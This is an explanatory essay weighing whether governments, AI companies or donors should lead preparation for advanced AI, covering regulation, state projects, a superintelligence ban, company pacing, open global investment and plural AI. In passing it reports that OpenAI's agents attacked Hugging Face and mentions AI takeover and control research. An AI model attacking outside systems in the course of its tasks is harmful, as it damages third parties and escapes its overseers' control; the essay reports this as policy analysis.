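# Who should lead preparation for advanced AI: governments, companies or wealthy philanthropists

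## What preparing for advanced AI means and what a leader would do

Advanced AI means AI systems at least as capable as today's best, up to systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The leading examples today are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. They began by answering questions in text, and now write software, run experiments and carry out tasks that would take a person many hours. Preparing for advanced AI means doing research and testing, building defences, and putting rules, response plans and agreements in place before a danger or disruption arrives. Governments, the companies that build the systems and wealthy donors each do part of that work, and each has advocates who want it to lead.

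People prepare now because the systems are improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, rates them by the length of programming task they can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human programmer. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gave METR's figures as four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The twelve-hour figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. By November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

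AI has also begun to speed up AI development. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on standard tests had risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR credited most of the acceleration to the company's use of its own AI, though human researchers still direct the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, models that act on their own over many steps, succeeded at 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

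Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI took its own measurements, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

### The work of preparation

Most preparation falls under six tasks. One is safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, a problem known as alignment, and to detect when they don't. Much of this research happens inside companies. At OpenAI, documented weeks of work on safety and alignment rose 77 per cent between January and September 2026, and OpenAI noted that the growth picked up after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Research added after an accident is still useful, but less so than if it had been done earlier.

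Testing establishes what a model can do and whether it has reached a level that calls for stronger precautions. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point where its AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development, as Rodriguez explained in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Anthropic reported in August that it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR, looking at much of the same data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this early warning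 threshold.

Someone also has to set and enforce rules. Developers write rules for themselves, such as Anthropic's threshold, but governments can write rules for others. Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Willison (2026) recalled in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that the US government placed it under export controls three days later, and users like him lost access to it.

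Defences strengthen whatever someone might use an AI system to attack, without changing the system itself. For cyber defence, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *AI #197* that the US government and eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that should hold against quantum computers. For biological defence, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* germ-killing ultraviolet lamps in indoor spaces, stockpiles of protective equipment, and infrastructure to identify and track new pathogens. These cyber and biological measures don't require access to an AI model.

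Crisis response means agreeing beforehand who will decide what, and which signal will prompt them to act. With AI, that signal may be hard to recognise, because each advance may look modest and leave no obvious time to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore propose agreeing on a trigger in advance, for example when AI systems have automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers.

The last task is to settle how people will share the power and benefits that advanced AI brings. One proposal in the same paper is to spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single government or company controls them all. This is the most openly political of the six tasks, and the one where starting late may do the most damage.

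### Tasks that cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote largely against the view that most of this work isn't worth doing now. Someone who expects AI to become very capable might think that if people fail at alignment, a system with the wrong goals will take control and nothing else will matter. They might also think that if people succeed, they can ask a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to handle the rest.

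MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the hardware available for running models grows about two and a half times. Multiplied together, those rates let the number of AI workers grow about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 per cent for human research effort. If the trends held until AI and human researchers contributed equally, total research effort would then grow roughly thirteenfold in a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress could arrive in less than a decade, a period they call an intelligence explosion.

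More research effort does not guarantee more discoveries, and they grant that fields with slow or costly experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less. Their forecast also extrapolates from trends of early 2025. METR's later finding at Anthropic supports one step in their argument, that AI can accelerate AI research, but does not yet test whether a century of progress could happen in a decade.

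"Grand challenges" is their name for the developments in such a period whose handling would significantly affect the value of present and future life. They include AI takeover, new weapons, seizures of power by people who control AI, damage to society's ability to reason together, the moral status of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. They also include opportunities, such as sharing out a vast increase in wealth. The challenges are hard because technology would accelerate while people and institutions mostly would not. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

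MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for starting some of the work early but accept that some can wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for example, searching by hand for drug candidates today has limited value. Nanotechnology will probably come late enough that only a few people need to study it now.

Some challenges come before the AI that could help with them. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a government or a company. A more capable system built afterwards would belong to that group, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

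Other solutions have a long lead time. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty or build an institution, and a superintelligence would not necessarily shorten that by much, because the delay comes from people bargaining with one another. Officials also need time to learn a subject. Politicians and chief executives serve for years, so those in office when the critical period begins will probably be there for most of it. This seems to me the soundest part of the argument, because it holds whenever technology moves faster than institutions, even if AI doesn't compress a century of progress into a decade.

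Precedents can also be set early and last for decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of space law, where the last significant international agreement had stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years and they expected major new ones by around 2027. But a bad rule written in haste could last just as long, and they concede that decision-makers in 1925 could not have foreseen most of what the following century brought. So they favour measures that improve decisions in general, or that look sensible across many possible futures.

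Their most unusual argument is that people will sign some agreements only while they do not know who will win. Suppose the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence. A government might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. The expected share is the same, so the preference depends on each further slice being worth less than the one before. Once a country has won, it no longer has a reason to sign, because it would be giving up everything for a part.

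That reasoning holds only if two things are true. The leaders on each side must care more about avoiding total loss than about total victory, which is plausible for most governments but doubtful for some leaders. The eventual winner must also be unable to abandon the deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that making such commitments credible is very challenging, though they think AI itself might help. The argument shows why an attempt would have to come early, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting the attempt to work.

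They also answer the worry that none of this will happen by comparing preparation to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire. They argue that much preparation costs little if it turns out to be unnecessary. That is fair for training officials or studying new institutions, but less so for mandatory testing or a deliberate slowdown, which they also discuss and which would impose costs on someone. The question of who should lead therefore includes who would bear those costs and who could make them do it.

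### The three candidates

Governments, the first candidate, include several kinds of bodies. Legislatures pass laws and approve spending. Agencies enforce the laws, buy equipment and respond to emergencies. AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test advanced models and advise on their risks. Governments also act jointly. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD back the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for policymakers first published in January 2025. In October 2025, the report's leaders published an early update because AI was advancing too fast for a yearly report to track (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*).

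Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They prepare through safety teams and published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They also have information that outsiders lack. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most research happens inside the companies, which makes it difficult for outside observers and policymakers to judge how fast progress is accelerating (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

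Wealthy donors are the third candidate, together with their foundations and the grantmakers who choose projects for them. They seldom do the work of preparation themselves, and instead pay researchers, testers and advocates to do it. METR is an example of what donations can support. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although the companies it works with give it access to their models and free use of them.

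### Leading and taking part

Leading preparation for advanced AI means setting its priorities, seeing that people carry them out, and answering for the result. Taking part is much easier. When METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, worked at Anthropic, everyone involved contributed something but no one was in charge. Anthropic opened its records to METR, but it denied a small number of METR's requests for data and decided how much of the evidence the public would see. It also had no power to make OpenAI or Google invite METR in. At the time, the Trump administration was encouraging AI companies to police themselves.

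Leading preparation also differs from building the technology. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, in the same weeks that METR was documenting how fast his own company was moving. A company can sincerely want more preparation and still put most of its effort into the next model. Skill at building models also does not carry over to every task. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that questions about nuclear weapons, missile defence or space law are not directly questions about how to design an AI. A government could organise defences against a pandemic without training a model.

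A leader of preparation needs five things:

- **Motive:** a reason to prepare that survives when preparation costs money, votes or a place in the race.
- **Money:** enough to pay for the work, soon enough to matter, and for as long as the work lasts.
- **Expertise:** people who understand the systems, and access to the systems themselves.
- **Authority:** the power to make others comply, including those who would rather not.
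- **Accountability:** an arrangement in which the leader must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences.

A candidate may be strong on one of these and weak on another, often for the same reason. Building AI systems gives developers both expertise and secrets to keep. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by saying that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but a reader outside the company cannot tell how much each one influenced the redactions.

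Governments often face a tension between answering to the public and moving quickly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key vaccine meeting almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one cause may have been a rule requiring at least fifteen days' public notice of such meetings. The rule is meant to let outsiders follow what the agency does, but in an emergency it also adds days of delay.

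Because donors don't depend on votes or sales, they can fund work that no voter or customer has asked for, but few people can correct them if they choose badly. Their money also doesn't give them authority. A foundation can pay for an independent test of a new model, but the company still decides whether to give the testers access.

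## The proposals and who makes them

Hardly anyone wants governments, companies or philanthropists to do all the preparation alone. Most advocates focus on one part of it, such as who writes the rules, who builds and owns the most capable systems, or who makes sure that nobody builds them. They say much less about pandemic defences or crisis plans, which a government could organise under almost any of these schemes.

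### Governments that regulate

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, worked out one of the more detailed plans for government leadership. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed four institutions:

- national regulation of frontier training;
- an international agency to check that regulation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites;
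- an agreement to control advanced chips, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT);
- a project in which the United States, its allies and AI companies build frontier AI together.

All four depend on chips. Nobody can train a frontier model without huge numbers of them, so governments that control the supply can deny chips to anyone who breaks the rules.

National regulation would apply to companies that use more than a set amount of computation to train a model. When Belfield wrote, the usual threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and he expected only a few companies to train frontier models, each once or twice a year. He grants that regulating models by what they can do would be more direct. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when someone may already have stolen it or done harm with it.

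A company above the threshold would start by telling the government about a planned training run. Later it would have to submit a written case that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do, and eventually it might need a regulator's approval to begin. Auditors would look for undeclared training runs. They could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that responds late may be busy with something else. Once a model was trained, a regulator could use independent tests to decide whether to allow its release.

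The international agency would hold national regimes to common standards and help spread the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes. The chips agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate, since a country without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a shared registry. Later generations of chips might be unable to start a frontier training run until several countries had approved it cryptographically.

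The argument for putting governments in charge is that a company wouldn't bear most of the harm an accident would cause, and has competitors who will carry on if it stops, whereas a government can impose rules on all of them. Belfield also thinks the job is unusually manageable, because regulators would have to watch perhaps five to ten companies, and many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three manufacturers, compared with six to 59 for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control. He concedes the plan would be much less effective if better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, made giant clusters of chips unnecessary.

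He also expected each requirement to lead to a stricter one, but that hasn't happened in the United States. By mid-2026 the government had set up reviews of models before release, but they were voluntary, as Andrea Miotti wrote in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

Some supporters of regulation do not want to halt AI. Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, called for a much bigger federal role in an interview in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), but he ruled out a moratorium and insisted that companies should be involved. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses as science fiction the fear that AI could kill everyone, but still favours independent testing and mandatory government standards, citing railways, aviation and nuclear energy as precedents.

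### Governments that build

Some people want governments to build advanced AI as well as regulate it. Their usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that made the first atomic bombs. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a version in which the United States and China run similar projects and race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Bostrom, a philosopher, prefers his own plan, but a state project does have attractions.

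One argument for government leadership is secrecy. At many government sites, staff work in windowless rooms, leave their phones outside and submit to vetting of their finances and private lives. If only one company imposed those rules, it would lose researchers to its rivals. Another argument is cost. If a single cluster of chips ends up costing a trillion dollars, as some people speculate, perhaps only a state could pay for it.

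A more peaceful model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. As particle accelerators grew, they became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so governments pooled their money. The same could happen with frontier AI. But CERN can include countries that distrust each other because particle physics has few military uses. Belfield thinks a joint American and Chinese AI project is neither feasible nor desirable.

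He prefers the example of the F-35 fighter. The United States leads that programme, Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft, and allies buy into tiers that determine how much technology they receive and when. He admits that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

His AI partnership would include allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, they would build larger clusters, absorb the remaining private and national projects, and eventually use inspections of the site to reassure adversaries.

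Each ally has something the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips. Britain and Canada have researchers, and France, Canada and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. The companies would take part because they could still make a profit. Belfield thinks nationalising them would either cost trillions of dollars or start a long legal fight.

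Belfield ranks companies, a single government and the partnership from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven properties that a project to build advanced AI should have.

| Property | Meaning | Companies | One government | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it shares the benefits broadly | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Thieves and spies cannot get the system out | 3 | 1 | 2 |
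| Safe | Nobody deploys the system until rigorous tests show that it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No race tempts developers to take shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | The project is unlikely to provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Those who run the AI are unlikely to turn it against people's rights or democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | The project has a realistic chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

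Companies come last on legitimacy, because they would be making decisions for all of humanity with little guarantee that they would share the gains, and last on safety, because the market rewards speed. A single government would guard the system best, but other states might expect it to use AI against them and might respond by racing or making threats. It could also use the system to undermine democracy at home. Such an effort can be closed even to senior officials, as when the managers of the Manhattan Project kept part of its money in an account hidden from the vice-president, the cabinet and Congress.

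A partnership would find it harder to keep secrets. It would be difficult to plan a surprise attack if a dozen allies and companies had to agree to it. The partners would also have to tell one another when training would start and what the tests found, and they could share some of that with an adversary to reassure it.

The rankings may overstate the partnership's lead. They don't show how far apart the options are or how much each property matters, and the three rows in which a single government comes last all reflect much the same worry, that one state would hold too much power. The partnership comes last on feasibility, and if it never starts, it can't deliver the other six properties.

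Its legitimacy also rests on rather limited power-sharing. Belfield expects Washington to take the final decisions, with allies free to object or leave. Yet he doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan could set up a credible rival project, because they rely on the United States for their defence. The countries that make most of the chips would therefore gain little influence by threatening to leave. He presents the comparison as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

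### Governments that prohibit

Miotti, who founded the campaigning nonprofit ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence. He thinks supervising the companies or joining them would not remove the main danger.

Part of Miotti's case in Persuasion is that AI models are opaque even to their developers, because engineers train them on enormous amounts of data rather than writing their behaviour line by line. He cites an estimate by Amodei that people understand about 3 per cent of what happens inside a model. He also argues that AI is improving much faster than research on controlling it. Even if a scientist found a way to control a superintelligence, he says, another company or country could still rush ahead without using it.

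That last step is the strongest, because it should trouble even someone who is optimistic about alignment. It is also why Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, rejects a mere slowdown, arguing that a slower path to superintelligence leads to the same outcome.

He thinks governments could enforce a ban because building frontier AI takes a large and visible industry. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, ASML alone makes the machines for them, and Nvidia designs most of them. The data centres use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. Countries that signed an agreement would stop development at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried it elsewhere. But if chips and algorithms keep improving, a much smaller site might be enough to build frontier AI within a few years, and inspectors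 could miss it.

Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries, rather than a global regulator. Its members would ban superintelligence at home, deter everyone else from developing it and leave other AI alone. In Britain, the member of parliament Alex Sobel introduced a bill along those lines on 8 September 2026. The bill would also require the government to seek an international agreement. More than 70 members of parliament and peers then urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support such legislation.

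The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) suggests that the vote may matter less than the shift to treating AI as a security problem. Once politicians see AI that way, they will accept economic costs that they would refuse in ordinary technology policy. In the United States, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari calling for Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, which goes further than Miotti does.

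Supporters of a ban doubt that the companies could do this themselves. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Hunt sees no sign that they will. If each company would stop only when the others do, someone outside the race has to make them all stop at once.

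Miotti defines superintelligence by its effects, as AI that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. A government enforcing a ban couldn't wait to see those effects, so it would have to stop companies at some earlier threshold. Any threshold would either forbid some harmless systems or risk allowing a dangerous one. The same problem led Belfield to propose regulating computation.

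Miotti's nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks. He writes in Persuasion that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, but several countries have built them since then. His ban has to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, because he believes one would be dangerous whether or not anyone chose to use it.

The reply in Persuasion argues instead that a ban could lead to deaths. The same AI that might design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, and advanced AI could help with asteroids, famine or climate change. This is a good objection to stopping all AI progress. It is a weaker objection to Miotti's proposal, which would let other AI continue, unless those benefits require the systems he would forbid.

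### Companies that act first

The case for company leadership starts with knowledge and speed. The people who train a model are usually the first to see it fail. They can change the training or hold back a release at once, while a legislature has to hear about the problem, agree on a remedy and pass it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

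Bostrom gives a broader reason. If AI starts to improve very quickly, someone close to the work will have to make judgements that no rule covers, just as a general has to trust commanders in the field because he cannot run a campaign by issuing regulations. Bostrom adds that the outcome will then depend heavily on the values and competence of whoever holds those posts, which is at least as much a reason to choose them carefully as to leave them alone.

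Anthropic's version of company leadership is a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes it as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed, so that AI companies start to compete on safety. Part of this works through hiring. When recruits tell Amodei that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

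thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but doubts the strategy. To keep its influence Anthropic also races towards superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to go faster as well. If the best practices in the industry are still inadequate, as he believes, spreading them is a poor return for the extra speed.

By September 2026 Amodei himself had concluded that competing on safety was not enough. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the three steps his essay proposed. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, to check whether it follows its own rules. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.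 He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

Amodei also wants laws, but because they take time, he argues that companies should set standards together in the meantime. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed on the need to slow down and promised to adopt the outside evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies could not carry out the plan alone. The last step is entirely up to governments, and Amodei notes that some coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

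Company leadership in this form is a stopgap, as Amodei, its best-known advocate, says himself. When an interviewer asked in 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few people making these decisions. In November 2026, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He meant them as a minimum and opposed any broad federal law that would override the states.

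### Joint oversight by democracies

Amodei does not want to hand AI to the US government either. In September 2026 a CBS interviewer asked whether he would give up the technology, or even the company, to the state. He said he might, to "the right combination of governments", as quoted in the newsletter Obsolete. He was concerned that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. He was unsure about handing anything over, but thought a group of elected governments might exercise oversight or "some kind of joint governance", and that this would take years to set up.

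According to Xataka's *¿Por qué esto no lo está construyendo el Gobierno?*, in the same interview he called it very strange that private companies are building such a technology, but made clear that Anthropic would keep releasing advanced models.

The newsletter Obsolete criticizes both the timing and the substance of his answer. Amodei has written that AI as able as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist within a year, so oversight that takes several years to arrange might come after the decisions that matter. The newsletter also argues that a democratic process would begin by asking the public whether anyone should build the technology.

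The timing objection is hard to answer. Amodei would let companies go first because laws are slow, but joint governance by several democracies would almost certainly be slower than a law in one of them. Until joint governance exists, the companies keep the lead he says they shouldn't have. His fear of a single government is still reasonable, and it would also apply to a Manhattan-style project in a democracy, since a later government could inherit the system.

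### A company that the world can buy into

Bostrom also fears concentrated power, but he would spread control through shares rather than through a body of governments. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI, people all over the world can own shares in them, and a government sets the rules. His most detailed example is a single American company.

1. The company, which he calls AGI Corp, sells shares to the public. Individuals, investment funds and governments around the world buy them.
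2. It issues several classes of share. All of them earn profits, but in his illustration a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A. The company might reserve the others for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some Class C shares going to founders and other key parties.
3. Rival powers may invest too, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country.
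4. Cooperating governments help AGI Corp to gain a big lead. They might offer it subsidies and tax breaks, restrict competitors' access to chips, and let it buy those competitors.
5. A strengthened charter gives its board more oversight than most large companies have. Ideally, charities with a duty to all of humanity also own a significant part of it.
6. The US government keeps its power to regulate. It can block an unsafe product, or stop development until the company meets safety and security standards.
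7. The same government promises not to nationalise the company or tax away its profits, ideally in laws and treaties. AGI Corp also places data centres in several countries, so that no one government could seize everything.

If several companies compete, the help in step 4 disappears and the model resembles the present situation. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions. A single company with a long lead could pause to fix a safety problem without being overtaken. Several companies would limit one another's power, and competition usually serves customers better.

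He gives three reasons for the model. First, it relies on property and company law, which people already understand and courts enforce, whereas a new institution for AGI would be untested. Second, it gives powerful people in many countries a financial reason to defend it, and offers rival states an alternative to sabotage or an all-out race. Third, it could start soon, with the companies and motives that exist now.

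A Manhattan-style project would need vast public funds and the consent of AI companies, which have strong reasons to resist. It would also give the government both the technology and the power to regulate it, while in Bostrom's model a company and a government could each check the other.

A CERN-style project would be fairer to different countries, but he asks how it could keep secrets with staff from all over the world. His closest comparison is Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a satellite network and gave members votes roughly in proportion to their investment. Unlike Intelsat, his model would admit private investors, who could make it harder for the host government to seize the company.

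Bostrom claims that open investment would be fairer than public ownership. A nationalised American project would exclude the about 95.8 per cent of the world's population who are not American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares, and at 0.96 for a national project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any.

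The comparison is fair for profits but much less fair for control. If some shares carry a thousand votes and others carry one, founders could hold most of the votes while the public holds most of the shares. The estimate for his own model leaves out this unequal voting power. He replies to complaints about inequality that realistic alternatives would give poor countries even less. That may well be true of a closed American project, but it is less clearly true of an allied one.

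The model also covers only half of the problem, as he acknowledges. It determines who owns the company, but governments would still have to write safety standards, monitor development and help workers who lose their jobs. Even someone who accepted the whole model would need a government to lead most of the preparation.

### Donors who start the work

Few people want donors to govern AI. Bostrom's proposal, in which charities would hold shares in AGI Corp alongside many other investors, is about as close as serious proposals come. Supporters of philanthropy usually argue that donors should start preparation and fund it until others are ready to take over.

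Alexander Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that donors can fill a gap left by governments and companies. Berger runs Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. He said that government will not move as fast as AI does, and that people don't necessarily want companies to regulate themselves. Donors can pay for public goods, such as independent research and testing, that benefit everyone but that no customer has a reason to buy. He also said that government safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that donors can train specialists now whom regulators could hire later.

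Berger's example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Coefficient had helped Redwood get started and gave it a $36 million grant in November 2025. Berger believes this expertise would not have existed without philanthropy. The episode supports his claim that donors can act early, but it gives no reason to think they could have taken charge, since Redwood was involved because OpenAI had invited it.

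Berger also gave Smith a more philosophical argument, that donors should support "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical case but neither the votes to win an election nor the customers to sustain a market. He includes farm animal welfare among them. AI safety was another when Coefficient took it up about ten years ago and other people found the interest strange. A donor could fund it to guard against an unlikely event with enormous consequences, which is hard for a politician to campaign on.

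This argument weakens as others start to fund the work. Berger says that Coefficient spends less on American democracy than it might because others already support that cause. By the same reasoning, donors should leave parts of AI preparation once governments fund them properly, and move on to whatever is still neglected. Donors would then lead only temporarily, by starting work before others do. There is a separate problem of how well they choose and who can correct them, especially for a grantmaker popular with the executives of one AI company.

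### No leader at all

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, thinks the search for a leader is dangerous. In *Plural AI* (2026), he argues that the greatest risk from AI is concentration of power, and that the safest world is one with many competing systems controlled by many different people or groups. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing family stories about a government that lied to its citizens.

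The answer depends largely on what kind of technology AI is. People who want tight control tend to compare it with nuclear weapons, while Naam compares it with the printing press. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that presses could spread serious evils and said the Church therefore had to control them. Naam argues that the pope was right to fear for the Church but not for the world. Martin Luther later used the press to break the Church's monopoly.

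He concludes from this that competition between companies with closed models is much safer than one dominant laboratory, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the danger of monopoly further. In his view, wide access also lets the people who run a hospital or a power grid use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. He expects cyberattacks to get worse in the near term, since attackers adapt faster, but thinks defence has the advantage in the long run. He would also like developers to use one another's AI systems to check their own.

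Naam's plan leaves a gap in preparation. He wants the whole field to cross-check its systems, but competitors don't do that unless someone arranges it, pays for it and acts on the findings. The checks would also help less if models from different companies shared the same faults. Distributing many systems among many owners would not produce a treaty or a stockpile of protective equipment. His argument supports limiting any leader's power more than it supports having no leader.

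Naam says he would change his mind if there were evidence that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Miotti believes that one could. If he is right, every additional developer adds another chance of disaster, but a ban would give governments sweeping control over a technology much like the press if he is wrong.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Leader | Tasks | Main reason |
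|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate frontier AI | National governments, later with an international agency | Approve training runs, inspect data centres, test models, control chips | Only a government can bind every company |
| Manhattan-style project | One government | Build advanced AI under state security | Strong protection against theft, and public money for very large clusters |
| CERN-style project | Several governments jointly | Share the cost of building advanced AI | No single country owns the result |
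| Allied public-private partnership | The United States, with allies and companies | Build frontier AI together, test it, reassure adversaries | Partners make secrecy and misuse harder |
| Ban on superintelligence | A coalition of governments | Forbid it at home, deter it abroad, monitor chips and data centres | No one knows how to control it, and one careless developer is enough |
| Company-led pacing | Frontier developers, until laws arrive | Admit outside evaluators, agree on standards, slow down | Those who build the systems know them best and can act first |
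| Joint governance | A group of democracies | Oversee the companies together | One government could abuse AI as easily as one company |
| Open global investment | A company with shareholders worldwide, under a host government's rules | Build AGI and share profits and votes; the government sets safety rules | It uses existing law and gives rivals a stake |
| Early philanthropy | Donors and grantmakers, for a time | Fund research, testing and training | They can pay for neglected work before governments are ready |
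| Plural AI | Nobody | Spread access, strengthen defences, let AI systems check one another | Concentrated power is the greatest danger |

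## Incentives: who gains from preparing and who pays

Preparation takes money and time, and most of its benefits go to other people. This weakens the assumption, shared by all the proposals for a leader, that whoever takes the job will want to do it. Much of preparation is a public good, which helps people whether or not they paid for it. If one laboratory works out how to tell when a model is deceiving its users and publishes the method, its rivals can use it too. If one country pays for a system that spots new diseases early, its neighbours are safer as well. Because everyone can hope that somebody else will pay, total spending is too low.

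A company keeps the revenue from a dangerous model while third parties bear most of the damage, which economists call an externality.

Companies have commercial reasons to do some preparation themselves. A developer that protects its models from thieves is guarding its own property, and a chatbot that behaves reliably attracts more customers. Companies have less incentive to do work that mainly protects outsiders, such as holding back a model that would be profitable but risky.

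### When preparing pays

A simple rule makes the gap between private and public interests easier to see. Suppose a measure costs c and lowers the probability of a disaster by Δp, and the disaster would cause a loss of L. The measure is worth taking for society if

Δp · L > c

Someone deciding alone has a different calculation to make. They bear only a share of the loss, s, and the delay might cost them a lead over their rivals. If q is the chance of losing that lead and V is what the lead is worth, they will act only if

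s · Δp · L > c + q · V

The last term is missing from society's rule because when one company loses a lead, another gains it. (If the rival is a hostile government, a country may reasonably count the loss of a lead as a real one.)

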